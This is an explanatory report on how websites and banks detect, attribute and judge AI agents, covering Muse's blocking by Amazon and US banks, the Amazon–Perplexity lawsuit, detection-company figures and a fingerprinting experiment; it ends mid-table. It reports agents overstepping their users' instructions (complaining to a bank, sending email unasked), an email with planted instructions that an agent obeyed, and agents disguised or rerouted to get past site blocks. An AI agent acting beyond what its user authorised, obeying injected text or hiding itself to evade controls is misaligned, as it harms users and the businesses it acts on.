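# Telling harmless AI agents from harmful ones on the open internet

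## What an outsider can see of an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools such as a web browser or a command line. For example, someone who wants a train ticket can describe the journey, and the agent searches for connections, compares fares, fills in the form and pays. Agents do this on the same websites that people use. Ordinary bots, which are programs that send requests automatically, such as a search engine's crawler, have also visited these websites for decades. A website's owner receives a stream of requests and often cannot tell whether an agent sent them, whose agent it was, or whether they are part of something harmful.

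*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent observes the current state of a page or a system, the model reasons about the next step and selects an action, a tool executes it, and the result feeds into the next decision. Much older systems, such as trading bots and ad-buying platforms, also ran without a human at every step. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) points out that their designers fixed the objective and the permitted actions in advance, so an observer could mostly list what such a system might do. An agent works out its intermediate steps as it goes, so nobody can write that list for it.

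### How a request travels

A bookkeeper at a small firm might tell an agent to fetch last year's invoices from a supplier's customer portal. She is the agent's operator, the person or organisation that deploys an agent and holds the account it runs on. The agent's program runs on her own computer or on a rented machine in a data centre. It opens the portal's sign-in page in a browser and sends a description of the page to the model vendor, the company that hosts the language model. Kang and colleagues explain that some products send a screenshot, while others send the page's underlying code or the accessibility tree, a compact list of buttons, fields and headings. The model replies with the next action, such as typing the user name into the first field. When the program clicks "sign in", the browser sends a request over the network to the supplier's server. The server returns a new page,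 the program describes it to the model, and the cycle repeats until the invoices are on the bookkeeper's disk.

The agent therefore communicates separately with the vendor and the website, and each sees only its own exchange with the agent. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call this the observability gap. They assume that the vendor logs the input, output, time, session and account for every call to the model, but the vendor cannot see what the agent then does with the output.

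The website has less information. Every visitor has to reveal an IP address and usually sets up an encrypted connection, according to *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), an essay by Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between many websites and their visitors. A visitor may choose to send more, such as a User-Agent header, a line of text that names the browser or program, but any program can put any name there.

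Four parties along the route hold different parts of the record. The affected party in the table is whoever the agent acts on, such as a website, a bank, or a person who gets a message.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Affected party | IP address, connection details, headers, the account in use, each page and click, the damage if there is any | The instruction, the model, the vendor, the operator's account with the vendor |
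| Network or cloud provider | A network provider: traffic patterns across many websites. A cloud provider: which customer rents the machine | The instruction, and whether the owner of an account agreed to the visit |
| Model vendor | Everything the agent sends to the model, the model's replies, the time, the session, the paying account | The agent's actions outside, the operator's other software, any model the operator runs privately |
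| Operator | The instruction, the settings, the tools and whatever logs the operator keeps | Often the effects on others; in a large organisation, sometimes the agents themselves |

An agent's operator should know the most about it. But Sundaram writes in *Our Vision for Securing the AI Agents Your Business Builds* that security teams may be unable to say which agents their company has, who owns them or on whose behalf each one acts. The piece announces products from the network company Akamai that are meant to answer those questions. The vendor's log and the affected party's log complement each other, but someone has to bring them together. Chocron and colleagues note that when agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the vendor from the attack traffic. If an operator runs a model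 on private machines, the traffic doesn't pass through a vendor, so there is no vendor's log.

### Four separate questions

People who worry about a strange visitor to a website tend to confuse four questions: whether it is automated, whether it is an AI agent, whose it is, and whether it is harmful. Detection means establishing that some activity comes from an AI agent. Attribution means establishing which product, vendor account or operator is behind it. The overseer, who is the person or institution that has to allow, stop or investigate the activity, cannot learn from either one whether it does any harm.

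A case from a telecom carrier shows that some questions about an agent are easier to answer than others. In September 2026, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, new traffic appeared on the carrier's sites. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) reports the analysis by Cequence, a company that sells protection against bots. Within three weeks the traffic grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, passed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts, and all of them presented themselves as an ordinary desktop browser. When a new version of that browser came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but its share of this traffic rose from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours, as one would expect if a single company were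 updating a fleet of browsers in its cloud.

So the traffic was almost certainly automated, and its date makes it fair to infer that it came from the newly launched agent. It signed in to particular customers' accounts, but this does not prove that those customers sent it. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let them continue under monitoring.

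In October, by contrast, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week under the name of a widely used consumer agent, all of them to the sign-in page and all ending in errors. The name was false, and the visits were credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen pairs of user names and passwords in bulk. Anyone who looked at the behaviour could see the harm at once, despite the false name. Both classifications are Cequence's own, but the pattern at the marketplace is hard to explain as harmless.

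Correctly identifying an AI agent does not establish whether it is harmful. Akamai's *Agentic AI Is Here* gives the example of a customer's AI bot that books a table at her favourite restaurant but could also book every table there in seconds.

Headline counts of bots mostly measure automation alone. In June 2026, Cloudflare's public tracker attributed 57.6% of web requests to bots. IBM's *The web's top user?* quotes engineers who were unimpressed, since the bots include search indexers and scrapers that have been around for years, and one person's question to a research agent can set off some 20 searches. The figure counts requests, so it would rise if the same people asked the same questions through agents.

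### One login, three explanations

Suppose the log of the supplier's portal shows a correct user name and password, an accepted security code and the download of twelve invoices in under a minute. This may be the bookkeeper's errand. It may also be a security firm using an agent to test, at the supplier's request, how much a stranger with a customer's password could take. Or a thief may have the password and the code, and want the invoices to forge convincing ones.

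The log can be identical in all three cases. The cases differ in permission, which a web request does not show. The bookkeeper gave an instruction, the security firm has a contract, and the thief has neither. Maynard, in *Silent Agents Are Already on Your Site*, makes this point about agents that sign in with credentials the customer handed over: "Nothing in the request says otherwise." Banks have run into this problem with personal agents inside customers' accounts.

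Some cases fall in between. The bookkeeper's agent might fetch the invoices and then, unasked, change the firm's delivery address. It would be the right agent, using the right password and acting for the right customer, but it would have done more than she wanted. Tang and Saadé therefore treat the authority behind an action as a separate question from who executed it.

The supplier can look for evidence outside the single session. It can telephone the bookkeeper, look up the schedule of security tests, or notice that a thief has emptied a hundred other accounts the same afternoon. But these checks take time, and an agent may finish in a minute, before the supplier can complete them.

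### What older bot detection took for granted

Website owners have long had tools against unwanted automation. One is robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may fetch, but it works only if a crawler's makers choose to obey it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agent products published in February 2026, found six whose makers explicitly state that their crawlers obey robots.txt. It also records that the makers of one agent, BrowserUse, advertise its ability to get past anti-bot systems.

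A site can use IP reputation without the visitor's consent. The site, or a company it pays, scores each address by its history and type, and may limit how many requests it accepts from that address. An address in a data centre is usually treated as more suspicious than one on a home connection. In an example from Cloudflare, a site that allows each client 10 requests a second might allow 100 from an address it believes many people share. CAPTCHAs are puzzles that people can solve but simple programs cannot.

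All of these tools rely on a convention that Maynard describes, in which the operators of welcome bots identified them openly. Search engines published their crawlers' names and IP addresses, so a site could confirm that a visitor was Googlebot. A program that hid was therefore probably harmful, and sites could treat signs of automation as signs of harm. But as Cloudflare writes, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans," and this method fails once customers send agents that a shop would like to serve.

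Many wanted agents are undeclared, meaning they give a website no verifiable sign of what they are. *FP-Agent* (2026) observes that browsing agents often drive a standard browser, so they send the same generic User-Agent string as a person's browser would. Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 21 have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, and only seven publish stable User-Agent strings and IP address ranges that a site could use to verify them.

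IP reputation is the weakest of these signals. DataDome, a bot-protection company, sampled traffic from Muse, Meta's personal agent, and found that 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure (Help Net Security, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, 2026). A rule against data-centre addresses would block nearly all of these customers' requests but admit a scraper that had rented home connections. A CAPTCHA can at best establish that a human is present, and the thief at the supplier's portal may well be human.

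A low bot score does not mean a visitor is safe either. Help Net Security reports that Cequence blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at one consumer brand in 31 days, and that about 82% of that traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. Many sites check very little. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome sent ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 sites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through. Both companies sell bot protection, so their figures deserve some caution, but they fit what the bargain would lead us to expect.

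### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a site stops checking whether visitors are automated and instead installs a detector for harmful visits. The detector catches 99% of harmful visits and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. Suppose also that the site receives one million agent visits and that the base rate, the share of those visits that are harmful, is 0.1%.

Of the million visits, 1,000 are harmful, and the detector flags 990 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless visits, which makes 9,990 false alarms. So 990 of the site's 10,980 alarms, or 9%, are correct.

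In words, the share of alarms that are right equals the harmful visits flagged, divided by all visits flagged. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of harmful visits that the detector catches and *f* for the share of harmless visits that it flags by mistake:

share of alarms that are right = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Reducing false positives makes the alarms far more reliable than catching more of the harmful visits does. Raising *d* to 100% would add only ten correct alarms and leave the same 9,990 wrong ones. Lowering *f* from 1% to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms correct. For nine in ten to be correct, *f* would have to be near 0.011%, or roughly one mistake in 9,000 harmless visits.

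The base rate matters just as much, so the detector's reliability can't be judged from the 99% and the 1% alone. The base rate also varies enormously with where one looks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports Cequence's finding that 63% of the visits claiming to come from agents of the AI search company Perplexity were probing for passwords, keys and similar secrets. It warns that any bot can borrow the name, so the figure does not implicate Perplexity. Among visits like those, the same detector would be right in more than 99% of its alarms.

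No comparable figure exists for agent visits in general. Help Net Security reports that in a sample of 281,627 agent visits from October 2026, 85% only read pages or compared products. This suggests that harmful visits are rare but doesn't measure how rare, because a program can read pages in order to steal their content, and most sign-ins are harmless. The mix is also changing fast. Infosecurity Magazine reports that among the established agents Cequence tracked, the share of visits that signed in, booked, bought, paid or managed an account rose from 1.4% in May to 13% in November, so a detector tuned in spring would have been handling rather different traffic by autumn.

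The harm a false alarm does depends on how the site responds. If the site in the example blocks every flagged visit, it turns away 9,990 harmless visits to stop 990 harmful ones. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alarm, reviewing all 10,980 takes 1,830 hours, about a year of one person's work. Cequence advises saving extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account. A wrongly flagged customer then has the inconvenience of entering one more code but can still finish the task.

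## Personal agents in shops and banks, autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for the general public that can handle email, keep a calendar, book restaurants and shop. A week later it topped the free apps in Apple's US App Store, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Muse works through a browser on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, as Maynard describes. Meta can therefore record both what a user asked for and what the agent clicked, while the shop or bank receives only the clicks.

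Muse can pay with a single-use card number and sign in to websites with passwords its user has given it. Those sign-ins led to conflicts, first with Amazon and then with several of the largest American banks.

### Amazon's block

Amazon asked Meta to exclude Amazon's shop from its AI agent, Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking the agent on the night of Sunday 20 September, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon then saw pop-ups warning that an unauthorised agent violated the shop's conditions of use.

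Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, and gave Amazon's grounds as security, privacy and transparency. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself, seemed to capture and store customers' credentials, and could open account pages and order histories. According to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, Meta had said at the launch that passwords go into secure storage, from which Muse can use them without seeing them. Meta also says that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, and that a monitoring agent called Sentinel approves anything it sends online. These measures are meant to protect the password and the user, but they do not let Amazon tell from a request that the visitor is Muse.

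Amazon evidently recognised enough of these visits to interrupt them. It presumably did so using Muse's fingerprint, the technical and behavioural traces that identify a kind of software.

Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. It sells advertising that an agent may never look at, and it builds its own shopping agents. Its spokesperson argued that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly, and that food delivery and travel sites normally ask businesses to opt in. Yet Amazon says its own tool for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out, a weaker rule than the opt-in rule it recommends to Meta. The block cost Amazon little in September because most people still used agents to research products, not to buy them.

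Maynard also cites press reports of users whose agents failed at Yelp, eBay, Zillow, Pizza Hut, Adidas and several airlines. Some of those companies had decided to refuse agents. At others, the existing anti-bot system detected automated purchasing and blocked it as it would for any bot, without anyone having made a decision about Muse.

### The banks' measures in October

On 13 October Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told analysts that the bank would not let outside agents into customers' accounts. He called them too risky for clients and for the bank (Hong 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*) and said there could be thousands of them (Cybernews, *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*). Dimon used "rogue agents" more loosely than this report does. The bank said it was blocking software to which customers had given their passwords, and such software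 still acts for a person.

Three more large firms took a position within days. The National Law Review (2026) compares the four:

| Firm | Date in 2026 | Measure | What the customer may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | Blocks outside agents that sign in with a customer's credentials | Share balances and similar data, read-only, through services such as Plaid; no transfers or bill payments |
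| Charles Schwab | 16 October | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | Use Schwab's own assistant; Schwab is developing connections through which outside tools can read but not move money |
| Citigroup | 16 October | Forbids third-party agents to sign in or transact | Give limited, read-only access through certain providers |
| Wells Fargo | Terms effective 24 November | No outright block; the customer carries the risk | Use an agent, though Wells Fargo may limit or end its access at any time |

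IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reports that Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, has argued that a human should stay involved when money leaves an account.

Schwab is the only one of these firms with a reported figure, and accounts of it differ. National Law Review writes that Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts by agents to move clients' money each week. IBTimes UK quotes the chief executive, Rick Wurster, as saying "tens and twenties" each week, about attempts by major agents. That could mean ten to twenty attempts or several dozen, either for each agent or for all of them together. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* says only that Wurster receives daily reports and that the numbers remain relatively small. Schwab can count only the agents it recognises, so a small number could mean that few agents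 came or that most of them got through.

Wells Fargo's new terms cover the agents that do get through. Using an agent is "at your own risk", the bank treats every transaction the agent starts as authorised by the customer, and it accepts no duty to monitor what agents do. JPMorgan has both a block and a similar rule. From 1 January 2027, a Chase customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does, and the bank may treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own. Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reports that Citi also makes customers responsible for their agents' mistakes.

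If a customer asks an agent to check whether a bill is due and the agent pays it twice, a bank with this clause can treat both payments as hers, whereas a bank without it would have to find out what she had asked for. It is unclear whether this would hold in a dispute because, as IBTimes UK points out, giving an agent access is different from approving each thing it does. National Law Review reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions but indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

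### Why an agent with a password looks like its user

A customer who wants an agent to manage her current account may give it her bank password. The agent enters her details on the bank's sign-in page. The bank then sends a code to her phone as a second check, and she passes it on to the agent. The bank's server gives the agent's browser a session cookie, a string of characters that the browser attaches to every later request to stay signed in. From then on, the bank records all the agent's clicks under her name.

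The agent has all of the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and the bank keeps no separate record of what it did. The second check, which relies on the customer's phone, can't stop an agent she wants to let in, because banks introduced it to stop thieves who have the password but not the phone.

The banks that block agents still permit open banking, in which the customer signs in on the bank's own page and approves a named service such as Plaid, which passes account data from banks to apps. The bank gives that service a token, a separate key that opens only what she agreed to share. The bank can see which service is using the token, limit it to reading and cancel it without changing her password.

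To connect Muse to their bank through Plaid, some users give Plaid their bank password, while others approve the connection on the bank's own portal. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) says most banks' guidelines forbid Muse's connection through Plaid. In its statements, JPMorgan objects to password sharing but expressly supports customer-authorised sharing through open banking providers.

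An agent that signs in with a customer's password presents the same credentials as the customer, but banks can sometimes still detect it. National Law Review therefore goes too far in calling such an agent indistinguishable from the customer. JPMorgan says it stops agents when it detects them, and a banking source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block such transactions. The speed of the clicks, the type of connection or the make of the browser may show that software is at work, but none of these signs shows whether the customer wanted a particular payment.

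### Agents that seemed to exceed their instructions

On 22 October the news site Axios reported that large US banks had found outside agents operating in customers' accounts, and that some appeared to do things their users had not asked for. Reuters confirmed part of this the same day, citing two people familiar with the matter who said that banks were blocking agents from accounts. Only Axios reported that agents appeared to have exceeded their instructions.

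In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills said that in many cases customers had just handed over their passwords. In others, she said, agents seemed to have acted without their user's approval. One had called a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder. She said the agents were largely following their users' instructions without the bank's permission, and did not describe any hacking or emptied accounts.

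"Unauthorised" can therefore mean two things in this story: that the bank's rules were broken, or that the agent did something the customer hadn't authorised. A customer who shares her password with an agent may break the bank's rules, but she did authorise the agent, and the source who spoke to Reuters warned against automatically calling such activity unauthorised. An agent that complains to the bank without being asked has gone beyond what she authorised, whatever the bank's rules are.

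A bank can establish that an agent exceeded its instructions only if it knows what they were. The instructions are in the customer's conversation with the agent, which the bank cannot see. The bank can ask the customer, but one who regrets a transfer has a reason to deny ordering it. A senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell different agents apart, and to tell an agent that a customer authorised from one that has gone rogue.

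Morgan Stanley gave a different account. Its spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although Axios's sources said that it had begun to block third-party agents. The bank told CBS News that it had seen no unauthorised agent activity at all. These denials may be true even if the bank is blocking agents, since it could be doing so as a precaution. But the bank could have missed agents that logged in with valid passwords, because they are hard to detect.

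Better evidence that personal agents sometimes exceed their instructions comes from outside the banks. Maynard reports on early testers of Instinct, an agent that operates a permanent cloud desktop with its user's stored credentials. One tester planted instructions in an email and watched the agent follow them. Another found that the agent had sent an email without approval. Instinct's privacy notice lists unintended payments among the risks. Similar things probably happen inside bank accounts, but nobody has shown how often. Axios did not report how many accounts were affected, and neither Axios nor Reuters confirmed that any customer had lost money.

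### What the detection companies measured

The banks published almost no figures, so most of the numbers come from companies that sell bot detection. One of these is Cequence, whose cases from a telecom carrier and an online marketplace appeared earlier. It sees only its own clients' traffic, and it uses its own software to label which visits come from agents and which are malicious.

The 414,210 credential-stuffing visits to the marketplace used the name Google-Agent. Cequence Security (2026) states that Google was not involved. According to Help Net Security, there were about one and a half times as many of these visits as genuine agent visits counted by Cequence that week across five industries. Counting visits by the agents' stated names would have more than doubled the total because of this attack alone.

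Names can also mislead. Cequence Security's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes a single actor who searched for credentials under the names of 32 AI bots. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, over the six months to mid-November, Cequence blocked 37,917 visits from bots that searched for secrets under agents' names. These visits rose from fewer than 30 a day in May to a peak of about 1,450 a day in mid-October.

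At the telecom carrier, by contrast, a real agent passed for a desktop browser until a browser update exposed it. The launch date would fit Muse, but Cequence did not name the product. Comparing how fast visitors update their browsers works only across thousands of visits, and only after a new version has come out. A bank can't use it to judge a single sign-in, because many people also have the latest browser.

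In Cequence's October sample, roughly 42,000 agent visits (15%) went beyond reading or comparing products to booking, buying, signing in or managing an account. Agents differ greatly in how often they take such actions. Muse did so on 51% of its visits in its first 30 days and accounted for 40% of all agent visits involving these actions in that period. A bank or shop that deals mainly with Muse therefore gets quite different traffic from the sample average.

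Among the agents that Cequence tracked from May to November, the share of visits in which they took action rose about ninefold, but the number of such visits rose by only 240%, or a little over threefold. The share grew faster because read-only visits fell by 73%.

DataDome counts requests instead of visits. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors*, reports nearly 25 billion requests from AI agents on DataDome's network between July and September, 41.5% more than before. Agents that drive a browser, such as Muse, sent a tiny share of these requests, though their total rose from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September. Muse sent 19.5 million in its first nine days.

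In DataDome's sample, 8.9% of Muse's requests reached sensitive functions such as sign-in pages, payment systems and forms. This figure and Cequence's 51% can both be right, because Cequence counts visits and a single visit consists of many requests for pages, pictures and scripts. If an agent makes one visit to buy a pair of shoes, and two of its 40 requests reach the payment system, then 100% of its visits involved an action but only 5% of its requests were sensitive. The two companies also have different clients and define their categories differently.

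Counts of requests or visits don't show how many agents there are. Muse's 19.5 million requests come to about 2.2 million a day. These could have come from about 2,200 users whose agents each sent 1,000 requests a day to DataDome's clients, or from more than 43,000 users whose agents each sent 50.

Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports that over 65% of the customers of Arkose Labs, which also sells protection against bots, had seen agents at sign-in, registration or checkout. Of the agent sessions Arkose classed as legitimate between July and September, 97.7% carried no verified identity. On this evidence, a bank that admitted only agents with a verified identity would turn away nearly all the legitimate ones.

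Defenders' confidence is a poor guide to their performance. According to Abu-Fadel, the device-identification company Fingerprint surveyed 300 leaders at US financial firms between June and August. Of these, 95% were confident they could tell genuine AI assistants from impostors, but only 45% reported catching and stopping impostors in real time.

### Block, allow reading, or judge each action

A site that blocks every agent doesn't have to work out which ones are harmful. Maynard accepts this policy for sign-ins and money transfers, where a mistake is expensive. Across a whole shop, it also stops customers who are trying to buy something, and they may go to another shop. Most agent visits are probably harmless, so most of the blocked visits would be too. In the Fingerprint survey, 40% of respondents said their main fear was losing customers by blocking legitimate assistants.

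Blocking an agent that identifies itself can also lead it to return in a form the site can't identify. When OpenAI's personal agent, Dots, works from the cloud, it signs its requests, which gives websites cryptographic proof of who sent them. It does not sign them when it works on the customer's own computer. Maynard quotes OpenAI advising users whose cloud browser is blocked to have the agent try the connected computer instead.

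Read-only access does more to prevent an unintended transfer, because the agent cannot make transfers at all, even if it misunderstands its user. Schwab plans to offer this access through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The protocol does not itself make a connection read-only, so Schwab has to set and enforce the permissions.

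Read-only access also has drawbacks. The customer shares a lot of private information, which in Muse's case can include balances, transactions, investments and mortgage details. The agent may act elsewhere on what it has read, for example by ordering a holiday because the balance looked high enough. And the customer still has to do many useful errands herself, such as changing an address or rescheduling a booking, even though they don't move money.

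American law on agents' access to bank data is unsettled. In October 2024, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share a customer's account data, free of charge, with third parties the customer had authorised. Bank trade groups sued, a federal court stopped enforcement, and the bureau is now reconsidering the rule. According to National Law Review, the revision is likely to influence whether a personal agent can count as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access.

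The remaining approach is to judge agents by what they do. For example, a site may let an agent browse freely but score each checkout for risk and ask the customer to confirm a new payee. Maynard recommends this, and his employer, Akamai, sells tools for it. Scalable Capital, a German bank, took a similar approach when it opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. According to Hong, the assistants could analyse a portfolio and prepare trades but could not make payments or withdraw money, and the user had to approve each trade.

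This policy is the most work for the site, which has to decide separately about each kind of page and action and keep those decisions up to date. The site may also exempt agents that it recognises, and Maynard warns that anyone who imitates a known agent's traces well enough will get the same exemption. A more fundamental problem is that a payment the customer ordered and one her agent made by mistake are the same action. The bank can tell them apart only by asking the customer, and if it asks too often, the agent is of little use to her.

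An experiment by Cequence seems to support judging agents by their actions. When agents were limited only by their logins and a fixed set of permissions, they attempted something outside their task in 44% of runs. When Cequence gave each agent a job description and compared every action with it, that rate fell to 1%, and the share of completed tasks rose from 76% to 95%. The study used Cequence's own prototype and concerned agents that an organisation deploys itself. The organisation can write job descriptions for such agents, but a bank has none for its customer's agent, so it could not make the same checks.

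### The case for letting agents in

The agent makers' main argument is that users should be free to delegate. A customer may compare prices, move her savings or cancel a subscription herself, so they see no reason she should need the shop's or bank's consent to have software do it. Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser, says users have the right to choose whatever AI they want. After the Axios report, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defended agents that customers authorise, writing on X that sharing a password with one may break a bank's terms but is "in no way" a cyberattack. He also called full access with a customer's credentials a different category of risk and suggested read-only permission as an alternative.

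The businesses that refuse agents also have money at stake. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move household savings from current accounts that pay about 0.1% into alternatives that pay between 3.3% and 5%. On a balance of $10,000, the customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. National Law Review cites one estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. A bank might therefore want to refuse even an agent that followed its instructions perfectly. The banks' security concerns may still be valid, but their financial interest is a reason to ask for more evidence than they have published.

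Meta told Hong that it was also developing Poppy, a standard for personal agents to identify themselves to companies as acting for a customer. Sierra, an AI customer service company, is building it with Meta and says it will also cover how an agent obtains the customer's permission. Poppy could resolve Amazon's complaint that Muse does not identify itself. But Amazon could still refuse an agent that identifies itself, and its dispute with Perplexity is largely about whether it is allowed to.

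### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an agent that can sign in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause this kind of shopping, and that Perplexity later resumed it and disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity called the suit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents because they don't look at Amazon's ads.

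In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban.

The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when Comet shops there. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The browser runs on the user's device and exchanges data with Amazon. The agent sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next but never communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The court therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using Comet as a tool. It added that a ban "would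 impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The judges limited their decision to the facts before them, which may not match Muse's. Muse's browser runs on Meta's machines, so Meta's cloud does exchange data directly with the websites it visits. The same reasoning could therefore lead a court to the opposite result, although no court has yet ruled on this. The decision also leaves shops free to rely on their terms of use and on technical blocks, as Amazon did with Muse seven weeks later.

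Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then pursued an amended suit in the lower court, and Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss it. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December the judge had dismissed some claims but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

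## An experiment in recognising agents by their traces

Amazon presumably recognised Muse by its fingerprint. Kang and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested how much a website's operator can learn from the traces an agent leaves. They built a small site and had six AI agents, 30 people and three conventional crawlers visit it. They then trained a program to identify from the site's records which of them had visited.

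### Seven pages that agents handle differently

The site had seven pages covering five situations. Three pages asked for an email address. Two of these looked identical, but their "submit" button worked on only one, and the third had an icon instead of the word. The fourth page had a scrolling panel with a button at the bottom that showed more text. On the fifth, a button appeared only while the cursor was over a panel. An agent that reads the page's code might find that button without moving the mouse, while one that works from screenshots has to hover over the panel first.

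The sixth page was a quiz whose answer buttons had internal names that didn't match the visible answers, so an agent that read the code might press a different button from one that looked at the displayed page. The seventh page showed a confirmation 1.5 to 3 seconds after a click, to test which agents would wait for it.

Three of the agents, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, are open-source, and the researchers ran them with the same language model, GPT-5-mini. The other three were OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, each with its own vendor's model. The researchers told all six to visit the seven pages in order, do one short, natural thing on each with made-up data, and move on without asking questions. Each agent made 30 visits.

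The 30 volunteers took the same route and viewed each page once. The crawlers (Nutch, Heritrix and Scrapy) made 30 visits each and followed the site's links. There were 300 visits in total, and the researchers knew the source of each one.

### Four layers of evidence

The server recorded when each request arrived, and the researchers used these times to compute nine measures of pace, such as the typical gap between requests. Claude sent its requests quickly and at the steadiest rate of the six agents. AutoGen left long gaps, and its rate varied widely.

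The TLS handshake, which sets up an encrypted connection, also leaves traces. The browser starts it with a message that lists the encryption methods it supports and optional extensions. The contents depend on the browser's build, not on the user's task. Skyvern's browser usually listed 17 extensions, and the other agents' usually listed 16. In 39% of Operator's sessions, the browser listed 28, which is typical of Firefox, a browser that none of the other agents appeared to use.

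After the handshake, each request carries HTTP headers, short lines of text about the browser and the request. Modern browsers add several headers that begin with "Sec-Fetch", which describe what a request is for and where it came from. Some combinations are impossible in a real browser. For example, a request for a picture inside a page can't have come from outside any page. Every request from Browser Use contained an impossible combination of this kind. AutoGen's headers contradicted each other. One usually named the Edge browser, while another named headless Chrome, which runs without a visible window.

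A script on each page recorded clicks, key presses, scrolling and mouse movements. Skyvern moved the mouse much further than the other agents did. Only Operator pressed keys on the pages with the panels and the quiz, which had no text to fill in.

Claude and Gemini had almost identical handshakes and headers, and Kang and colleagues suggest that they share a back-end system. A simpler explanation may be that both models were driving the same browser, since Anthropic and Google each supply a model that proposes clicks and keystrokes, while the developer supplies the browser. Their behaviour on the page still distinguished them, because Gemini typed more than any other agent and Claude varied least from visit to visit.

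### What the classifier got right

The program that sorted the visits combines 200 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a visit, such as whether the handshake listed more than 16 extensions, and the program pools the results. In each of 30 rounds, the researchers held back one visit from each type of visitor, trained the program on the remaining 29 of each type, and tested it on those held back.

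They report accuracy, the share of visits labelled correctly, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each type of visitor. For Skyvern, precision is the share of visits labelled "Skyvern" that came from Skyvern, and recall is the share of Skyvern's visits that received that label.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the program labelled 20 visits "Skyvern" and was right about 18 of them, its precision would be 90%. Skyvern made 30 visits, so recall would be 60% and F1 would be 0.72. The macro F1 score is the plain average of the F1 scores for all types of visitor, so an agent that the program never recognises lowers it even if the program does well on the rest.

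| Evidence from the full visit | Types of visitor | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Least recognised (F1) |
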